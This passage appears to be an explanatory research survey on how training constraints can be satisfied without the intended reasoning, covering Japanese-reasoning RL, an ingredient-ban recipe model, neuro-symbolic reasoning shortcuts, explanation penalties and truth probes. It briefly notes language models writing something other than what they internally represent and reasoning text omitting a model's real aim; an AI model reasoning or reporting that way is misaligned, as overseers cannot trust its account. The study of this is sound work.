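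The reward had almost no effect on Qwen-3-8B, a general model. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of its 192 reasoning samples contained any Japanese. As in the earlier example with four attempts, a reward cannot reinforce behavior the model almost never produces. Swallow, a version of Qwen with extra training on Japanese text, switched completely to reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps. Jinnai had first shown it examples of Japanese reasoning and given it partial rewards for format, language and correct answers.

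The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese on every test question, by a loose measure that required at least one hiragana character. It was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English tests of mathematics, science and coding. It did worse on Japanese versions of the science and mathematics tests, where one might expect reasoning in Japanese to help.

It also scored below Swallow, its starting point, on tests of social judgment. It scored 86.7% to Swallow's 88.3% on moral questions drawn from everyday life in Japan, and 72.2% to 75.9% on similar questions translated from English. The largest gap was on Jubaku, a cultural benchmark, where it scored 85.8% to Swallow's 97.9%. Because the scores fell on both Japanese and translated questions, Jinnai suspects that training mostly on mathematics, coding and logic weakened the model's social judgment.

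The language constraint may therefore have caused only part of the loss. The study did not include a model trained on the same tasks to reason in English, which would have helped separate the two effects. Training also penalized responses longer than 4,096 tokens, so CAT-Thinking may have learned to reason too briefly. On one biology question that both models answered correctly, its reasoning was 1,646 characters long and Qwen's was 11,963.

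The reward also required at least ten tokens of reasoning, and this rule changed the wording. In 85% of samples, the reasoning began with a question about whether the model was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai's explanation is that this question was an easy way to reach the minimum.

Jinnai concludes that capability alone does not yet justify making a model reason in Japanese. More Japanese training data may recover some of the lost capability. The size of the loss also seems to depend on the language. In 2026, Daniil Gurgurov and colleagues reported little loss when they moved a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish.

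### A ban on five ingredients

A badly stated constraint can create a conflict between compatible goals. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients missing from the recipe, regardless of whose cooking the text described.

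For each of 100 new dishes, Agarwal then asked the model which ingredients it would choose and which ones a professional chef would typically use in the traditional dish. The table shows how often the model left all five ingredients out of its own choice, and how often it named at least one of them when asked about the chef.

| Training | Model avoids all five | Chef uses at least one |
|---|---|---|
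| None | 4% | 93% |
| Edited recipes | 90% | 36% |
| Reward for avoiding the ingredients | 92% | 14% |
| Reward that depends on the question | 3% | 91% |

The ban worked, but it distorted the model's account of other people's cooking. Avoiding an ingredient doesn't really conflict with describing how others cook, since a cook who avoids garlic can still know that chefs use it. Agarwal argues that the models learned to suppress certain words instead of learning a rule about their own choices. The reward, which depended only on the missing ingredients, did more damage than the edited recipes, which still contained plenty of ordinary cooking knowledge. A KL penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the damage.

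The last row shows Agarwal's attempt to fix the problem by rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients when asked about its own choice and for including them when asked about a chef's. When one behavior improved during training, the other tended to get worse, and the final model included the banned ingredients almost everywhere. The experiment used only 300 training dishes and changed only a small set of added parameters, so a larger model, or the same one with more training, might learn the distinction. Agarwal suggests putting both questions into a single training example, or telling the model explicitly whose choices it is describing.

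## Whether a satisfied constraint shows the intended reasoning

Agarwal's recipe models obeyed their ban without learning the intended rule. A smaller example shows that a model can make this kind of mistake and still satisfy its constraint perfectly. Suppose a network looks at pictures of two handwritten bits and has to report their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gives the right answer, because reversing both bits doesn't change whether they are equal. It never violates the constraint on any possible input, so more data, a larger penalty weight or a hard constraint would not expose the mistake.

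There can be many such misreadings. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) count them in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* for a network that takes both bits as input together. The network can read 00 as either 00 or 11, since both have an XOR of 0, and it has two choices for each of the other three pairs. That makes 2⁴ = 16 readings that always give the right answer, of which 15 misread at least one pair. If one network instead reads each bit separately, the only wrong reading left is the one that swaps 0 and 1.

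### Reasoning shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which a neural network infers concepts, such as the digits in a picture, and a logical rule connects them to the answer. Training usually supplies only the correct answers, so the concepts are hidden variables. A network takes a reasoning shortcut when it infers concepts that fit the training answers as well as possible but do not match the true concepts.

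Write g for the true concepts, α(g) for the network's reading of them, and β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A reading fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings α that pass this test, minus one for the intended reading. If the data cover every combination of concepts and the network can learn any reading, each answer produced by M combinations multiplies the number of passing readings by M^M. XOR therefore has 2² × 2² = 16 passing readings. In a driving task with 21 yes-or-no concepts, just the rules for moving forward and stopping allow 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ readings, or about 10⁶⁹¹.

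The count shows only that shortcuts exist, so Marconato and colleagues also tested whether networks learn them. They used DeepProbLog, which enforces the rule strictly, and the semantic loss and logic tensor networks, which penalize violations. The tasks included finding the XOR of three bits and adding two handwritten digits, and the training data covered every combination. When the network saw the whole input at once, strict enforcement did not prevent shortcuts. Every accurate model learned one for the bits, and between 83% and 100% did for the digits.

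When a single network read each bit or digit separately, none of the accurate models learned a shortcut. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three bits changes their XOR, so a network that makes this mistake now gives the wrong answer. In the addition task, two pictures of the same digit add up to twice its value, so the sum determines how the network must read that digit.

Reading each digit separately is not enough when the data cover only some combinations. In another experiment, the network saw only the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. It could get all three right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. That reading fails at multiplication, because 0 × 2 would become 1 × 1. The table gives the F1 score for the digits, on a scale from 0 to 100.

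| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

With the semantic loss, the system scored 99.5 on the sums but got almost no digits right. Training on both tasks fixed the problem in all three systems, but designers can't always find a second task that rules out the remaining shortcuts.

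Labeling some of the concepts is a more direct remedy. In a third experiment, the training data contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Labels for the digits 4 and 9 should have been enough to determine all the others. For example, a network that reads 4 correctly must also read 6 correctly to satisfy 4 + 6 = 10. With these labels alone, DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks still had digit scores below 1. Adding a term that encouraged the network to use all ten digits with equal frequency raised DeepProbLog to 88.0 and logic tensor networks to 98.6, but the semantic loss reached only 41.5. As with physics-informed networks, training may fail to find the right solution even when the constraints determine it.

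The driving task used real dashcam images. DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 71.4 for the car's actions but only 39.4 for the concepts behind them. Labeling the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The low concept score matters if someone reuses the network under different rules. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops correctly, since both are reasons to stop. But an ambulance that uses the same network and may cross red lights in an emergency could drive into people.

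Some remedies need no extra labels. One makes the network reconstruct the picture from its concepts, which discourages it from treating two different digits as the same. It would not prevent the XOR reversal, because the reversed bits still contain all the information in the originals. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) concludes that such remedies reduce the number of shortcuts but cannot prevent them in every application, while concept labels can prevent them but are expensive.

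### Checking the rules and admitting uncertainty

More recent work tries to tell in advance whether a set of rules permits shortcuts. In 2025, He and Li showed that a network can learn the right concepts from answers alone only if exactly one reading satisfies all the constraints. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) reports that testing whether any two concepts can be swapped is not enough to rule out shortcuts, because exchanging three or more in a cycle may also satisfy the rules.

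The game of rock, paper, scissors has such a cycle. Suppose a network looks at two hands and is trained only on which one wins. If it swaps rock and paper, it will get some results wrong, but if it reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, it will get every result right. The 2026 paper proposes a logical procedure for checking whether the constraints leave only the intended reading. If they don't, a designer would know to add a rule or some labels before training.

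If several readings remain, the model should at least be uncertain which one is right. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as giving equal probability to all sets of concepts that cannot be told apart from the data. Many networks cannot represent this because they predict each concept independently. For the bits 10, an ideal separate reader would give 10 and 01 a probability of 50% each. An independent network that gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1 gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 a probability of 25% each, so half its probability is on the wrong XOR. Training penalizes that, which pushes the network to be certain of one reading without evidence for it.

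The BEARS method instead trains several networks to give correct answers while disagreeing about the concepts as much as possible, then averages their predictions. In the driving task, such networks agree about green lights but may disagree about pedestrians and red lights. A designer can then see which concepts to label. The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports that 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice. It also describes a 2026 method by Emile van Krieken and colleagues that matches or improves on BEARS with a single network that can represent dependencies between concepts.

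### Constraints on explanations

Instead of naming the concepts a network should use, a person can mark the parts of the input that it should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turn these marks into a penalty,

λ Σ_d (∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²,

where d runs over the marked input features and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The derivative, known as an input gradient, measures how strongly a small change in feature x_d affects the predictions. If it is 2 for one marked pixel, that pixel adds 4λ to the loss. A pixel with no effect adds nothing.

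Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade matched the digit, from white for 0 to dark gray for 9. In the test images, the shades were random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test. A network trained and tested on digits without squares scored 96% on its test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%.

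Choosing λ by validation, the usual method, would have failed here. The network that relied on the squares would score better on held-out images with the same squares, so the best λ would appear to be zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equal in size.

A small penalty is weaker evidence than the test result. An input gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so a slight change in shade could leave a network's output the same even if a large one would alter it. Replacing the shades with random ones tests large changes directly.

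Higher test accuracy does not always mean that a model has learned to look in the right place. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studies visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about a picture. These models often guess from the question alone. If most questions about sports in the training data have the answer "tennis", a model can do well by answering "tennis" without looking at the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset has different patterns of answers in training and testing, so that such guesses fail.

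Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on this dataset by penalizing models that were not sensitive enough to the regions people considered important. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the importance scores reversed, so that the models had to attend to irrelevant regions, and again with random scores. The table gives test accuracy, which was 40.1% without either method.

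| Regions the model had to attend to | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the rows were not statistically significant, so the gain of 8 or 9 points did not depend on what people knew about the pictures. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the penalties interfering with training. Training accuracy fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%, which suggests that the models had partly forgotten the link between questions and common answers. Forgetting helps when the test uses different patterns from training, but on a related dataset where the patterns were the same, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

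To check this explanation, the researchers tried a penalty with no information about images. It pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

Models trained on the regions that humans marked as relevant based their correct answers on those regions more often than the other models did. But the region they relied on most was among the three most relevant in only 30% of correct answers for HINT and 20% for SCR. Judging the constraint by the improvement in accuracy alone would therefore greatly overstate what it achieved.

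The results of Ross and colleagues are less open to this objection because their test changed exactly the feature they had marked. In another experiment, two rules fitted a set of small color images equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule until the researchers penalized the corners, and then it learned the top-row rule, so it mattered which pixels they marked. They did not repeat the digit experiment with random marks, which would have been a useful check.

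### Consistency as a guide to belief

A language model may represent whether a statement is true even when it writes something else. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) presents contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find such a representation without true/false labels. The method uses only the logical relation between a statement and its negation. It scored poorly in the comparison by Wen and colleagues.

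For each question, the researchers give the model one text with the answer "yes" and another with the answer "no". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, assigns the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The loss for the pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to one. The second prevents the probe from giving every text a probability of 50%. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.3, the loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. At 50% each, it is 0.25. The loss is zero if one probability is 1 and the other is 0, whichever is which, so a probe with zero loss may still have true and false reversed, like the network that reversed the bits.

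*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy this requirement. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so. Suppose h is 1 when a question has any chosen yes-or-no property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 when it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has probabilities that add up to one, and the smaller of them is always zero. Its loss is therefore zero on every question, although it has nothing to do with truth.

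The proof doesn't show that a real probe will find such a feature. A simple probe may be unable to represent it, and the model may not encode it clearly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, they added one of two unrelated words to the end of each prompt about a film review, and the probe learned to detect which word was added instead of whether the review was positive. In another, the prompt included a character's opinion, and the probe learned to detect that opinion. They conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activity. Truth may be that feature on some datasets, which would explain why the method sometimes works.

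In 2024, Walter Laurito and colleagues tried to make the distracting features less prominent by grouping similar patterns of activity and normalizing each group before training the probe. This improved accuracy, but they acknowledged that it does not distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated character would know. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that future unsupervised methods would still have this problem. Wen and colleagues' coherence search does better than consistency alone, but it still favors concepts the pretrained model already has.

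### Tests that could tell the difference

One test is to change an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes as it should. In the driving system, a researcher could switch the concept "red light" from no to yes and check that the car stops. But a system with strict logic will always pass, even if its network confuses red lights with pedestrians. The test shows that the answer depends on the step, but it doesn't show whether the step means what its name suggests.

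Testing what a concept represents requires changing the input. If a researcher edits a pedestrian out of a picture and the concept "red light" switches off, the network was using that concept for pedestrians. The same test exposes the reversed bits, because changing a handwritten 0 to a 1 changes the network's reading from 1 to 0.

A language model's answer also may not depend on its written steps. Suppose a model writes that a journey takes 12 minutes, and a researcher changes this to 15 and lets the model continue. If the final answer stays the same, the model may have ignored that line or corrected the error. If the answer changes to match, the line had an effect, but the text may still omit the model's real aim, as it often did in Yan and Hewitt's experiments.

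Researchers can also keep some concept labels out of training and use them only for testing. These labels need to cover the combinations of concepts that matter, since a network may identify pedestrians correctly at green lights and incorrectly at red ones. A new task can also reveal misread concepts, without requiring concept labels. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always computes XOR correctly, but on a task that tests whether both bits are 1, it will output "yes" for 00.

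Without labels or a second task, researchers can train several networks and compare the concepts they learn. If two networks disagree about a concept, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks can share a mistake. In the experiment with three sums, only one wrong reading of the digits fits all three, so networks that got the sums right and the digits wrong had probably all learned the same shortcut.

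The experiments of Shrestha and colleagues suggest checking a constraint by repeating the training with deliberately wrong knowledge. If irrelevant regions, false rules or random marks improve the results just as much, the improvement did not come from the knowledge. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, since a model that had learned to use the picture should not get much worse on its training questions.

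A test loses some of its value once developers train on it. Pres and colleagues propose rewarding a model if its decisions change in the way its explanations imply. A model could learn to pass that test on the kinds of changes used in training and fail on others, so developers would need to reserve some kinds for testing.
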